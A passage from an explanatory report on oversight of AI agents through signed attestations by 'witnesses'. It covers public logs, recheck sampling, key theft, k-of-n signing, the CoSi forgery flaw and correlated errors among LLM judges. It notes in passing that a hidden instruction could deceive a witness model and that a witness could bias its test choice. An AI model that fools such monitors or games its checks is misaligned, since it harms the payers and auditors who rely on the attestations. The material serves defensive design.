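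Public logs make a false certificate detectable but do not prevent one. A log's operator accepts any certificate from a recognised authority, because it cannot know whether the website's owner asked for it. Browsers may also accept a certificate on the operator's signed promise to log it within a set period, traditionally 24 hours. An attacker can use a false certificate until the owner notices and browsers start to reject it.

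Mittal proposes similar logs for attestations about agents. In the invoice job, C would refuse any attestation that was missing from the log, and W would search the log for attestations it never issued. A thief with W's key would then have to publish every forgery where W could find it. C would also have to delay its payments, perhaps by a day, so that W could object before the money was gone.

A log is less useful if W is dishonest or mistaken. A website's owner can spot a certificate it didn't order, but nobody can tell from a hash that a "PASSED" verdict is wrong, so someone has to compare the verdicts with the invoices and purchase orders. The log can still prove that W published a false attestation and prevent W from quietly withdrawing it.

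### Checks that others can repeat

Mittal would guard against dishonest witnesses by requiring evidence that others can check. For example, a witness tests an agent on a public benchmark, then publishes a signed transcript and the random seed, a number that lets others reproduce the test's random choices. Anyone can then repeat the test and catch a witness that invented its results. Mittal compares a witness whose work can be checked this way to a notary rather than a judge.

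Mittal writes about an agent's general ability, but the idea also applies to a single file. W would record the hashes of the invoices and purchase orders, its program version, its policy, the verdicts it checked and the result of each comparison. An authorised checker with access to A's documents could then repeat the work. If W used a fixed program to compare totals, the results should be identical.

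Mittal also suggests that a witness post a bond, money it would forfeit to a harmed customer if a repeat check exposed inflated results. The proposal is untested. Mittal's paper includes a simulation with assumed figures but no measurements from a live system.

#### How much to recheck

C does not need to repeat every check. As in the earlier example with ten files, suppose it rechecks each result with probability s. It skips any one false result with probability 1 − s, so it skips all m of them with probability (1 − s)^m. With s = 5% and m = 60, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The formula is also a good approximation if C rechecks a fixed share of a large set. The table shows the chance of missing every false result for some invented cases:

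| Share rechecked | 1 false result | 10 false results | 60 false results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | Under 0.001% |

Random checks can expose a witness that lies often, but they usually miss a single lie. A thief who needs only one large payment would escape a 5% random check 95% of the time. C should therefore recheck every payment above a certain sum and a random sample of the rest. C should draw that sample only after W has signed all the results, so that W cannot be careful with only the ones C will check.

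The formula assumes that a recheck always exposes a false result. If it does so only half the time, rechecking 5% of results gives each false one a 2.5% chance of being caught, and the chance of missing all 60 rises to 0.975^60, or about 22%.

The same arithmetic helps set the bond. Mittal's general condition is that cheating must cost more than it gains. If a false attestation earns W $1,000 and C has a 5% chance of catching it, W must stand to lose more than $20,000 for the average penalty to exceed the gain.

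#### What nobody can repeat

Some checks depend on conditions that a later checker cannot recreate:

- **Past events.** A second witness can examine records of whether B's agent opened every purchase order, but it cannot watch the agent do the job again.
- **Changing sources.** A price or web page may be different tomorrow, so W has to save a copy of what it saw.
- **Irreversible actions.** Nobody can repeat a bank transfer or an email without causing its effects again.
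- **Variable or withdrawn models.** A model may give a different answer the second time, or its provider may have replaced it.
- **Restricted material.** Only someone with access to A's documents, or to a private set of test questions, can repeat a check that used them.

Mittal accepts that where a check is not reproducible, the customer is back to trusting the witness's authority.

Variable models also make it hard to tell an honest witness from a dishonest one. In Rowstron's tests, 29% of the answers about the code alone changed between two runs. The runs were not exact repeats, because the paper was different, but they suggest how unstable such judgements can be. If exact repeats differed as often, 100 rechecks of an honest witness would produce about 29 mismatches. So C could not fairly take W's bond after a single mismatch. It would have to ask a person to settle the disputed cases or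 look for an unusually high rate of disagreement.

A successful repeat does not prove that W chose a suitable test either. W could pick a sample of easy invoices, report the result accurately and publish everything. Mittal warns that public logs expose fabricated results but not subtle bias in the choice of tests.

### Recovering from a compromise

If W is compromised anyway, the people who relied on it have to work out which attestations they can still use. Suppose W has signed 100 attestations a day under the same key since 1 January. As in the earlier example, a thief copies the key on 10 June and W revokes it on 20 June. An auditor who first sees the attestations in July would have to doubt all 17,100 genuine ones. Outside timestamps or shorter-lived keys would reduce that number:

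| Arrangement | Genuine attestations in doubt |
|---|---|
| One key, no outside timestamps | 17,100 |
| One key, with an outside timestamp on every attestation | 1,100 |
| A new key every day, no outside timestamps, thief copies one key | 100 |
| A new key every day, no outside timestamps, thief copies every key from 10 to 20 June | 1,100 |

An honest log or time-stamping service would not confirm the false date on a backdated attestation, so the auditor can still accept every attestation that has an outside timestamp from before the theft. If W knows only that the theft happened on or after 1 May, the number of attestations in doubt rises from 1,100 to 5,100.

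Short-lived keys also help when revocation notices arrive late. If C accepts each key for only one day, a stolen key becomes useless for new payments the next day, even if C never hears about the theft. However, W needs a longer-lived key to certify the daily ones, and it should keep that key offline because a thief who steals it can certify any number of new keys. In Agentic Witnessing, the enclave creates a new key for each audit, and the processor's key certifies it. WireTap and TEE.fail threaten such a system because they target the processor's key.

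A processor's owner may be able to recover from an attack by resetting the processor. Under Platform Ownership Endorsement, a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, so old endorsements no longer apply and statements forged under the old identity fail. The reset does not remove the physical weakness, so the owner also has to keep attackers away from the machine.

If a hidden instruction deceived W's model, revoking the key is not enough. C also has to find every attestation that the same trick could have affected, so each attestation should record W's model version. Mittal proposes that evidence about an agent expire after a set time or when the agent's underlying model changes. C could apply the same rule to W and require new checks after W replaces its model.

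Another witness then has to recertify the doubtful results, starting with any that C has not yet paid for. The new witness can repeat a judgement if A still has the documents and their hashes match a record that the attacker could not alter. If each check took as long as Rowstron's audits, 1,100 of them would take 15 to 65 days one at a time, although the witness could run many in parallel. The new attestations must give the date of the new check.

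Nobody can recreate a recording attestation in this way. If B submitted its file again in July, a new witness could certify only that B sent it in July. To show that it delivered the file in June, B would need other evidence from June, such as an outside timestamp or a signed receipt from C.

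## How can several witnesses certify the same result?

C could replace W with three witnesses, W1, W2 and W3, and pay only when at least two of them have signed. B would send each file to all three. Someone who stole W1's key could still forge W1's attestation, but C would not pay without a second one.

### Redundancy and division of labour

Extra signatures protect C in this way only if they support the same fact. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, by Jakob Salfeld-Nebgen, an agent must collect signed statements from three services before it can release new software. The first statement is that the tests passed, the second that enough reviewers approved the code, and the third that a scan found no serious security flaws. A central program, the hub, verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule.

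No single party supplies all the facts behind the decision, but each fact still depends on one service. If an attacker controls the security scanner, the other two services will not detect this, because they checked different facts. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a compromised service undermines the guarantees for the conditions it covers.

The invoice job could have the same structure. W1 might attest that the verdicts match the purchase orders, W2 that the suppliers' bank details are genuine, and W3 that nobody has already paid the invoices. Suppose, using invented figures, that each witness has a 1% chance of being compromised and a 2% chance of being offline, independently of the others. The risks accumulate as they did in the chain of five steps. There is about a 3% chance that at least one of the three attestations comes from a compromised witness, and the job stalls about 5.9% of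 the time because a witness is offline.

This arrangement may still be worthwhile, because three specialists can check more than one generalist can. But each specialist is a single point of failure for the fact it certifies. To remove that weakness, C needs several witnesses for each fact.

### The k-of-n rule

A k-of-n rule accepts a result when at least k of n named witnesses have signed it. If each witness has a probability p of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that exactly i of them are compromised is

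(n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick i witnesses out of n. An attacker can get a false result accepted if at least k witnesses are compromised, so the chance of false acceptance is the sum of these terms from i = k to i = n. For a 2-of-3 rule and p = 1%, that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The same formula covers outages. A result stalls when fewer than k witnesses are online, which means that at least n − k + 1 are offline. With the invented figures of 1% for compromise and 2% for outage, the results are:

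| Rule | False acceptance | Blocked by outage | Compromised witnesses needed to forge a result | Compromised witnesses needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | 1% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 1-of-3 | 3.0% | 0.0008% | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 5.9% | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.008% | 3 | 3 |

The 1-of-3 rule is less safe than a single witness because an attacker can target whichever witness is easiest to compromise. Browsers ran the same risk with certificate authorities such as DigiNotar.

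The 2-of-3 rule beats a single witness on both measures. The 3-of-3 rule makes forgery hardest but obstruction easiest, because one compromised witness can block a result by refusing to sign. The last two columns add up to n + 1 in every row, so for a fixed number of witnesses, C can make forgery harder only by making obstruction easier. These figures assume that the witnesses fail independently, which is often untrue.

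C can count attestations together only if they carry the same output hash, task identifier and nonce, and make the same claim. If W1 checked every verdict and W2 checked a sample of 20, C has only one attestation for each claim. C should also count witnesses rather than keys, so that W1 cannot satisfy a 2-of-3 rule by signing with two keys.

### Disagreement and dishonest votes

Witnesses that judge a result can disagree. If W1 and W2 report "PASSED" and W3 reports "FAILED", a plain 2-of-3 rule lets the payment through. C could instead treat any "FAILED" as a veto.

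Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, designed and simulated a system for software development that combines a k-of-n rule with a veto. Several validators act as judging witnesses, and each examines a piece of work and returns "pass", "warn" or "blocker". A single "blocker" stops the work. Otherwise, the work proceeds once enough validators have passed it.

In one simulation, three honest validators were each right only half the time:

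| Passes required | Bad work approved | Good work refused |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 10.5% | 52.5% |
| Two of three | 6.1% | 64.9% |
| Three of three | 1.6% | 87.6% |

A stricter rule therefore catches more bad work but also stops more good work, even if nobody is dishonest and every validator is online.

In another simulation, Prifti and colleagues used five validators with 70% accuracy and replaced zero to five of them with compromised ones. They ran 20,000 trials for each combination of rule and number of compromised validators.

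The compromised validators first approved everything. When all five validators had to pass the work, less than 1% of bad work got through with up to two compromised validators. The rate was 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four and 100% with five. Under a majority rule, the rate reached 2.2% with only two compromised validators. The rule requiring a single pass was the weakest and let through 0.8% of bad work with one compromised validator.

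Most of the protection behind those rates came from the veto. Under the unanimous rule with four compromised validators, bad work gets through only if the one honest validator passes it, so an honest validator must wrongly pass about 14.8% of bad work. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule with two compromised validators, an attacker needs a pass from at least one of the three honest ones, which has a probability of 1 − 0.852³, or about 38%. The simulated majority rule let through only 2.2% because an honest "blocker" could overrule the majority.

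The compromised validators then blocked everything, and one was enough to stop all good work under every rule, because the veto applies before the system counts votes. Prifti and colleagues defend the veto by arguing that a false alarm is visible. The log shows which validator blocked the work, and a person can settle the dispute, whereas nobody may notice a false approval. They concede that no voting rule in their system withstands both attacks, and that defending against compromised validators requires other measures.

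C could adopt the same compromise. A "FAILED" from any of the three witnesses would hold the payment until a person had looked at it, and a witness that often raised false alarms would lose its veto. The witnesses would have to send their results directly to C rather than through B, as a single judging witness would.

The evidence for this design comes only from simulation. Prifti and colleagues also tested their system on real programming tasks, but with a single validator.

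### From separate signatures to a collective one

With three witnesses, C can collect three separate signatures and check each one. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), Syta, Tamas and colleagues consider this practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses. Beyond that, the signatures take too much space and time. One common type of signature occupies 64 bytes, so 8,192 of them would add half a megabyte to every attestation.

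Their alternative, CoSi, compresses thousands of signatures into one. An authority called the leader drafts a statement and asks the witnesses on a published list to cosign it. In the invoice job, W could be the leader. A thief with W's key would then have to either compromise enough of the other witnesses or show the forgery to honest ones, which may publish everything they sign.

CoSi builds on Schnorr signatures. Each witness has a secret key x and a public key X = gˣ, where g is a number that everyone knows. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which finding X from x is easy but finding x from X is practically impossible. The leader arranges the witnesses in a tree with itself at the top, so that each witness communicates only with the one above it and the few below it. A round has four phases:

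1. **Announcement.** The leader sends word down the tree that a round is starting, and may include the statement S.
2. **Commitment.** Each witness picks a random secret number v and computes a commitment, V = gᵛ. It multiplies this by the commitments it receives from below and passes the product up. The leader ends up with the product of all the commitments.
3. **Challenge.** The leader hashes the combined commitment together with S. The result, e, is the challenge, and the leader sends it down the tree with S.
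4. **Response.** Each witness computes r = v − e × x, adds the responses from below and passes the sum up. The leader ends up with the sum of all the responses.

The collective signature consists of e and the combined response. To check it, C multiplies the witnesses' public keys into a combined key. C then raises g to the power of the combined response, raises the combined key to the power of e, and multiplies the two results. The secret keys cancel out, leaving the combined commitment. C hashes that with S and should get e again.

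Here is a toy example with g = 2, in which the hash happens to give e = 5. Public keys and commitments are remainders after division by 23, and responses are remainders after division by 11:

| Witness | Secret key x | Public key 2ˣ | Random number v | Commitment 2ᵛ | Response v − 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| W2 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| W3 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Combined | Nobody knows it | 4 | Nobody knows it | 9 | 6 |

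The signature is (5, 6). C computes 2⁶ × 4⁵ = 65,536, which leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 23. This remainder matches the combined commitment, although C never saw any of the three secret keys. Real systems use numbers with more than 70 digits.

Multiplying keys together could let a dishonest witness produce signatures that appear to include W1. The witness would take a key of its own, divide it by W1's public key and register the result. W1's part would then cancel out of the combined key. To prevent this, CoSi requires every witness to prove that it knows the secret key behind its public key.

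#### Missing witnesses and flexible rules

If a witness is offline, the leader can rebuild the tree without it and record its absence in the signature. C then leaves the missing witness's key out of the combined key. Because the signature shows exactly who took part, C can apply any acceptance rule.

Syta and colleagues suggest giving some witnesses more weight, or grouping them by region and requiring enough signatures from enough regions. The rule can also depend on the situation. A phone might require cosignatures from half the witnesses before it installs an update automatically, but few or none if its owner starts the update by hand. C could require all three witnesses for large payments and two for small ones.

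In CoSi, a cosignature means that the witness saw the statement and did not immediately find an error, not necessarily that it judged the statement to be right. Syta and colleagues let a witness that runs out of time sign anyway, continue checking and raise an alarm later. They also suggest that the leader collect two collective signatures, one for having seen the statement and one for having validated it. C could then tell whether the witnesses had validated the statement or only recorded it.

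#### How fast it was

Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, with a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between witnesses. A round with 8,192 witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three, although their abstract has "under two seconds" for over 8,000 witnesses.

| Method | Practical limit in the tests |
|---|---|
| Splitting one signing key among all the witnesses | About 32 witnesses |
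| Collecting separate signatures | About 256 witnesses |
| CoSi | At least 8,192 witnesses |

The collective signature took less than 100 bytes when nearly all the witnesses signed. If many were missing, the record of who had signed could add one bit per witness, bringing the total to about 1,100 bytes for 8,192 witnesses.

These results show that thousands of signatures can be collected quickly, but the test did not measure how long thousands of witnesses would need to judge a file before signing. Each of Rowstron's audits by a judging witness took at least 20 minutes. The simulated witnesses also ran in one laboratory, so the experiment did not test how to find thousands of independent ones.

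### A flaw in CoSi, and its successors

CoSi's designers did not prove it secure, and it later turned out to have a serious flaw. In *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can forge a collective signature if an honest witness takes part in several signing rounds at once. Bryan Ford, a co-author of that paper, had also worked on CoSi.

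The attack works because responses can be added together. Suppose a dishonest leader opens 15 rounds with W1 and collects W1's 15 commitments before setting any challenge. The leader can change each round's challenge by varying its own contribution, so it searches for contributions that make the 15 challenges add up to the challenge for a sixteenth, forged statement. W1 then answers 15 harmless requests, and the sum of its responses completes a signature on the forged statement, which W1 never saw.

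Drijvers and colleagues estimate that the search takes about 2⁶² steps with 15 simultaneous rounds, which is feasible on modern computing clusters. With 127 rounds, it takes fewer than 2⁴⁵ steps. A busy witness that serves many delegates could easily have that many rounds open. The researchers also proved the security of a restricted version of CoSi in which a witness finishes one round before starting the next, but the proof requires stronger assumptions about how the witnesses register their keys.

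They also proposed a replacement, mBCJ, and proved it secure under a standard assumption. It collected signatures from 16,384 signers in about two seconds, similar to CoSi, but needed 73% more processor time with small groups. *Achieving Maximum Efficiency in Schnorr-based Multi-signature and Applications in Blockchain* (2023) lists later replacements that also resist this type of attack: MuSig-DN, MuSig2 and DWMS. Schemes based on BLS signatures have no commitment phase, so each witness can sign in a single step.

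Public logs have gone back to the simpler method. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, each outside observer countersigns the log's root separately, and users check that they have enough signatures. This is sensible for small groups. The infrastructure is still new. In April 2026, Google was running observers for development and staging (final testing before release), but was still preparing one for production.

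With three witnesses, C does not need CoSi or its successors. Three separate signatures take up less than 200 bytes, and keeping them separate means that a flaw in a method for combining signatures cannot put all three at risk.

### When witnesses also have to agree with one another

A plain threshold is enough when C only needs assurance about a particular file. Suppose up to f witnesses may be dishonest. If C requires f + 1 signatures, at least one comes from an honest witness. With 2f + 1 witnesses, the dishonest ones cannot block the result by refusing to sign, because at least f + 1 honest ones remain. For f = 1, this gives the 2-of-3 rule.

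The threshold alone does not prevent the witnesses from certifying two conflicting statements. Suppose B prepares two versions of file 7, one for C and one for an auditor. B shows the first version to W1 and the second to W2, and each signs the only version it has seen. W3 is dishonest and signs both. Both versions have two signatures, so C and the auditor accept different versions.

A fourth witness and a 3-of-4 rule prevent this. Any two groups of three witnesses out of four share at least two members. At most one of those is dishonest, so an honest witness would have to sign both versions, and it will refuse if it has kept a record of what it signed. Protecting against f dishonest witnesses takes 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures. In an example from Syta and colleagues, 1,000 dishonest witnesses out of more than 3,000 could not rewrite a log or get two conflicting versions of it signed.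 A 3-of-3 rule would also prevent conflicting signatures, but one dishonest witness could block every result by refusing to sign.

Even the 3-of-4 rule may leave the witnesses unable to certify either version. If two honest witnesses have signed one version and the third has signed the other, the dishonest witness can withhold its signature, and neither version gets three signatures. To settle on one version, the witnesses need a protocol for Byzantine agreement, which lets a group reach a common decision even if some members lie or send different messages to different members.

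*Enhancing Bitcoin Security and Performance with Strong Consistency via Collective Signing* (Kokoris-Kogias, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2016) describes PBFT, the best-known practical protocol. A leader proposes the next entry in a shared record. Each member checks the proposal and tells the others that it is prepared to accept it. A member with 2f + 1 such messages announces that it is ready to commit, and the entry becomes final once 2f + 1 members have announced this. If the leader cheats or stalls, 2f + 1 members can replace it.

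CoSi does not provide agreement by itself, but Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues extended it into ByzCoin, which does. In PBFT, every member sends messages to every other member, which becomes impractical in large groups. ByzCoin uses rounds of collective signing instead. In tests, 144 members agreed on a one-megabyte block of Bitcoin transactions in less than 20 seconds, and 1,008 members agreed on an eight-megabyte block in 90 seconds. ByzCoin relies on CoSi's signatures, so a new system of this kind would need one of their safer replacements.

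C does not need this agreement for an ordinary payment, because it keeps its own record of the files it has accepted and can refuse a second version of file 7. Agreement becomes necessary if several payment companies rely on the witnesses to keep one shared record, such as a list of paid invoices. Without it, two companies could receive different versions of the list and both pay the same invoice.

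### Who controls the witnesses?

Somebody has to choose the witnesses, store the list of their keys and run the program that counts their signatures. An attacker who cannot compromise two witnesses may target one of these roles instead, so each can become a new single point of failure.

The choice of witnesses matters most when the party making it has an interest in the result. In CoSi, the leader chooses the witnesses and publishes the list. If B were the leader, it could name three of its own subsidiaries. Opening the list to anyone would not help, because an attacker could register enough fake witnesses to reach the threshold. Syta and colleagues therefore accept that somebody must select the witnesses.

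Relying parties often leave that selection to whoever supplies their software. Sigsum, a system for publicly logging signatures, lets users check that enough observers have countersigned a log. According to Debian's manual page for the checking program, *sigsum-verify*, users can write their own policy, a file of logs, observers and thresholds, or name a ready-made one. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes the ready-made policies that come with the program. These are convenient, and probably better than what most users would write, but anyone who could alter them before release could change the rule for everyone who uses them.

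The stored rule also needs protection. TrustBloc's *Witness Policy* describes a server on which an administrator sets the minimum number of witnesses in a configuration database. The minimum can be zero, and the server refreshes its copy of the rule every 30 seconds by default. An intruder with access to that database could therefore remove the requirement in about half a minute by setting the minimum to zero, without stealing any witness's key.

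Separate organisations can also depend on the same list without sharing any keys. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes an observer that updates its list of logs every 15 minutes from a single site, witness-network.org. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a test observer that takes its list from the same site every three minutes, and Google also directs log operators to that site. The shared list saves each log's operator from approaching every observer separately. But if the three witnesses in the invoice job used a shared list to decide which delegates to serve, an attacker who removed B from it could stop all three from signing B's files.

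The counting program can fail without any attacker. In the first runs of their simulation, Prifti and colleagues' program counted warnings as approvals, so all their voting rules produced the same results. They noticed only because they expected the rules to differ. In normal use, C might never find out that its 3-of-3 rule was behaving like a 1-of-3 rule. C should regularly test the program with files that lack a signature, carry the same witness's signature twice or include a "FAILED".

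In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, the hub combines most of these roles. It stores the witnesses' public keys, checks their signatures, applies the rule and either performs the action or issues permission for it. An intruder who controlled the hub could ignore every witness. Outsiders can recheck the hub's decisions from its log, but the money may already be gone by then.

C can reduce these risks by keeping the list itself, requiring two employees to approve any change and waiting a day before a change takes effect. It can also store a hash of the current list and rule with each payment. C's own verifier is still a single point of failure, but it adds little risk, because an intruder who controls C's payment software can send money without any attestation. A hub run by another company would give attackers one more target.

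## What if the witnesses can fail together?

With the invented figures used so far, an attacker can get a false result past a 2-of-3 rule 0.03% of the time, but only if the witnesses fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault or attack makes several witnesses fail together. For example, W1 and W2 might keep their signing keys with the same cloud company, or all three witnesses might use models that misread the same invoice. Even a small chance of such a failure can cancel most of the protection C gets from extra signatures.

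### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a voting program takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

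Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already undergone several million tests.

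Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, in a passage quoted by Jack Ganssle, editor of The Embedded Muse.

A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input with different wrong results. A voting program might detect some of those failures. The experiment therefore shows that the programs failed on the same inputs, but not that they gave the same wrong answers.

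The students' programs failed together without sharing code. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite later theoretical work that attributes these shared failures to inputs that are hard for everyone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of bad files are easy and each witness misses 0.1% of them, while 10% are hard and each witness misses 9.1% of them. Each witness then misses 1% of bad files overall. If all bad files were equally difficult, two independent witnesses would both miss 0.01% of them. Because difficulty varies, they both miss about 0.083%, roughly eight times as many, even though neither has influenced the other.

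### How many witnesses does C really have?

Let p be the chance that a witness misses a fault, and let r be the correlation between two witnesses' misses. If r is 0, the misses are unrelated. If r is 1, both witnesses miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If two witnesses have different miss rates, p and s, the chance that both miss a fault is p × s + r × √(p(1 − p)s(1 − s)), where r is the correlation between their misses. If each witness misses 10% of faults, that chance is 1% when r is 0 and about 5% when r is 0.44.

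Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to convert n correlated witnesses into an equivalent number of independent ones. The derivation compares how much the average result varies:

1. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The variance of one witness's result is p(1 − p).
2. The average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n.
3. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each witness's result now tends to move with the n − 1 others.
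4. The number of independent witnesses with the same variance is therefore n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, three witnesses are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 1.8. The effective number stays below 1/r, which is 2, however many witnesses C adds.

The effective number describes the reliability of an average vote. It does not give the chance that every witness misses the same fault. For that, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering. Suppose a shared component makes all the witnesses miss a fault with probability g. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that all k witnesses miss it is

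g + (1 − g) × qᵏ.

If there are several shared components, g is 1 minus the product of the chances that each one causes no shared miss. Suppose a shared model causes a shared miss 3% of the time and a shared document host does so 1% of the time. Then g = 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4.0%. With q = 5%, the results are:

| Similar witnesses | Chance that all miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 4.2% |
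| 3 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 4.0% |

Adding similar witnesses cannot bring the share of faults they all miss below g, the common-cause floor. Two witnesses that each missed 8.8% of faults but failed independently would both miss only about 0.8%. Under this model, C gains more from one witness with different components than from any number of similar ones.

### The 2-of-3 rule with a shared risk

The same reasoning applies to theft and dishonesty. Suppose each witness still has a 1% risk of compromise, but a tenth of that risk comes from an event that compromises all of them, such as a break-in at a shared key-storage service. The shared event has a probability of 0.1%. When it does not happen, each witness has a separate risk of (0.01 − 0.001)/0.999, or about 0.90%. For the 2-of-3 rule, the chance of false acceptance is

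0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.00901² × 0.99099 + 0.00901³) ≈ 0.00124, or 0.124%.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of the risk:

| Share of each witness's risk that is common to all | 2-of-3 rule | 3-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.039% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 0.124% | 0.101% |
| 50% | 0.508% | 0.500% |

With independent witnesses, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts the risk by a factor of about 30. If a tenth of each witness's risk is shared, the same change cuts it by less than a fifth. C would do better to move one witness's keys to another service. Even with the shared risk, the 2-of-3 rule has a risk of 0.124%, about an eighth of the 1% risk with one witness.

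If each witness is offline 2% of the time and a tenth of that downtime comes from a shared cause, the 2-of-3 rule stalls about 0.30% of the time, compared with 0.12% if outages are independent.

### Nine judges, two votes

The component that judging witnesses share may be the way language models reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often nine models from seven families made the same mistakes. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority choice as the right answer.

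The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. It was 2.35 on a second set of sentence pairs, 2.48 on a task that asked for the better of two explanations, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

The panel was barely more accurate than its best member in the main test and less accurate in the other three:

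| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Better explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

C could not simply hire the best model, because it would need correct answers to find out which one that was.

Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the sentence pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed. Disagreement was still a useful warning, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model dissented.

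Choosing models from different companies did little to help. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the models were from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. More complex ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that did better on one task and worse on another.

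Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those people disagreed on most, so the majority label was not always clearly right. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. The larger uncertainty for C is that comparing invoices with purchase orders is a different task from classifying sentences, and Kohli did not test anything like it.

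Later work supports the general finding but suggests a larger benefit from using different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges built on openly available models were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. Error correlations averaged 0.24 across different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, they would do so by chance 33% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which are the ones C would most want as witnesses.

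A cheaper kind of judge may also make the same errors as the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a decision model called Jev with three language models. In 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, the median answer of the language models was the same wrong answer.

#### Is there a floor?

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the nine-judge result to estimate the common-cause floor. Two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of about 0.44. If each witness misses 10% of faults, their model gives a floor of 4.6%, so nearly half of a witness's misses have a common cause. Under IEC 61508, an engineering safety standard, the expected share for electronic systems of diverse design is roughly 0.5% to 5%.

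They also acknowledge that 4.6% is only an upper limit. A model in which some faults are simply harder than others can produce the same miss rates for one and two witnesses without any floor:

| Witnesses | All miss, shared-cause model | All miss, varying-difficulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Data on pairs cannot distinguish the two models, but Kohli also reports how often all nine judges were right or wrong. Fitting each model to the average error rate and correlation in the main test gives a rough comparison:

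| Outcome in the main test | Shared-cause model | Varying-difficulty model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine wrong | 16% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| All nine right | 12% | 29% | 29.0% |

The varying-difficulty model fits far better. This favors C because extra judges would then keep reducing the number of faults that everyone misses, although much more slowly than independent judges would. The result covers only ordinary mistakes on one task. An attacker who finds an instruction that fools every witness, or breaks into a service they all use, creates a shared cause of failure, and adding witnesses then can't reduce missed faults below a certain floor.

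### Counting the corruptions an attacker needs

Correlations are hard to estimate for attacks because attacks are rare and deliberate. C can instead list each attestation's dependencies and count how many an attacker would have to corrupt. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines a count of this kind for agents that take actions such as paying invoices.

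Each attestation has a dependency set, made up of every party whose corruption would be enough to remove it. Suppose W1 and W2 run on the same cloud service and W3 runs on its own machines. The three dependency sets are {W1, cloud}, {W2, cloud} and {W3}. The number of corruptions needed to remove every attestation is the size of the minimum hitting set, which is the smallest group that includes at least one member of each dependency set. Here that group is the cloud and W3, so two corruptions can remove all three attestations.

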